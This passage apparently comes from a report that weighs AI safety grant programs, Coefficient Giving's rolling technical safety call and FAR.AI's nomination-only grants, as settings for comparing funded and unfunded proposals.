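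Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has run a larger call for technical safety research. According to the grant directory Granted AI, it expected to spend roughly $40 million and accepted proposals at any time. A near-miss comparison is difficult with a rolling call because there is no single ranking or fixed funding line, but the donor could still compare proposals that its staff scored similarly. Applicants begin with a 300-word expression of interest, according to Granted AI, and asking them what they would work on without the grant would add little work. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes work with the funder's technical team, mentions grant investigations and write-ups, so some internal records probably exist.

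FAR.AI's grants are the least suitable. According to its page *Grantmaking*, the organisation had $12 million from Open Philanthropy and considered only researchers nominated by experts, because it lacked the capacity to evaluate more. The page lists four grants, all to university researchers. One supports Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich to study topics including data poisoning, which Liang's group was publishing on in 2017. Without open applications, the natural comparison group would be the nominees FAR.AI did not fund, if someone kept a list of them.
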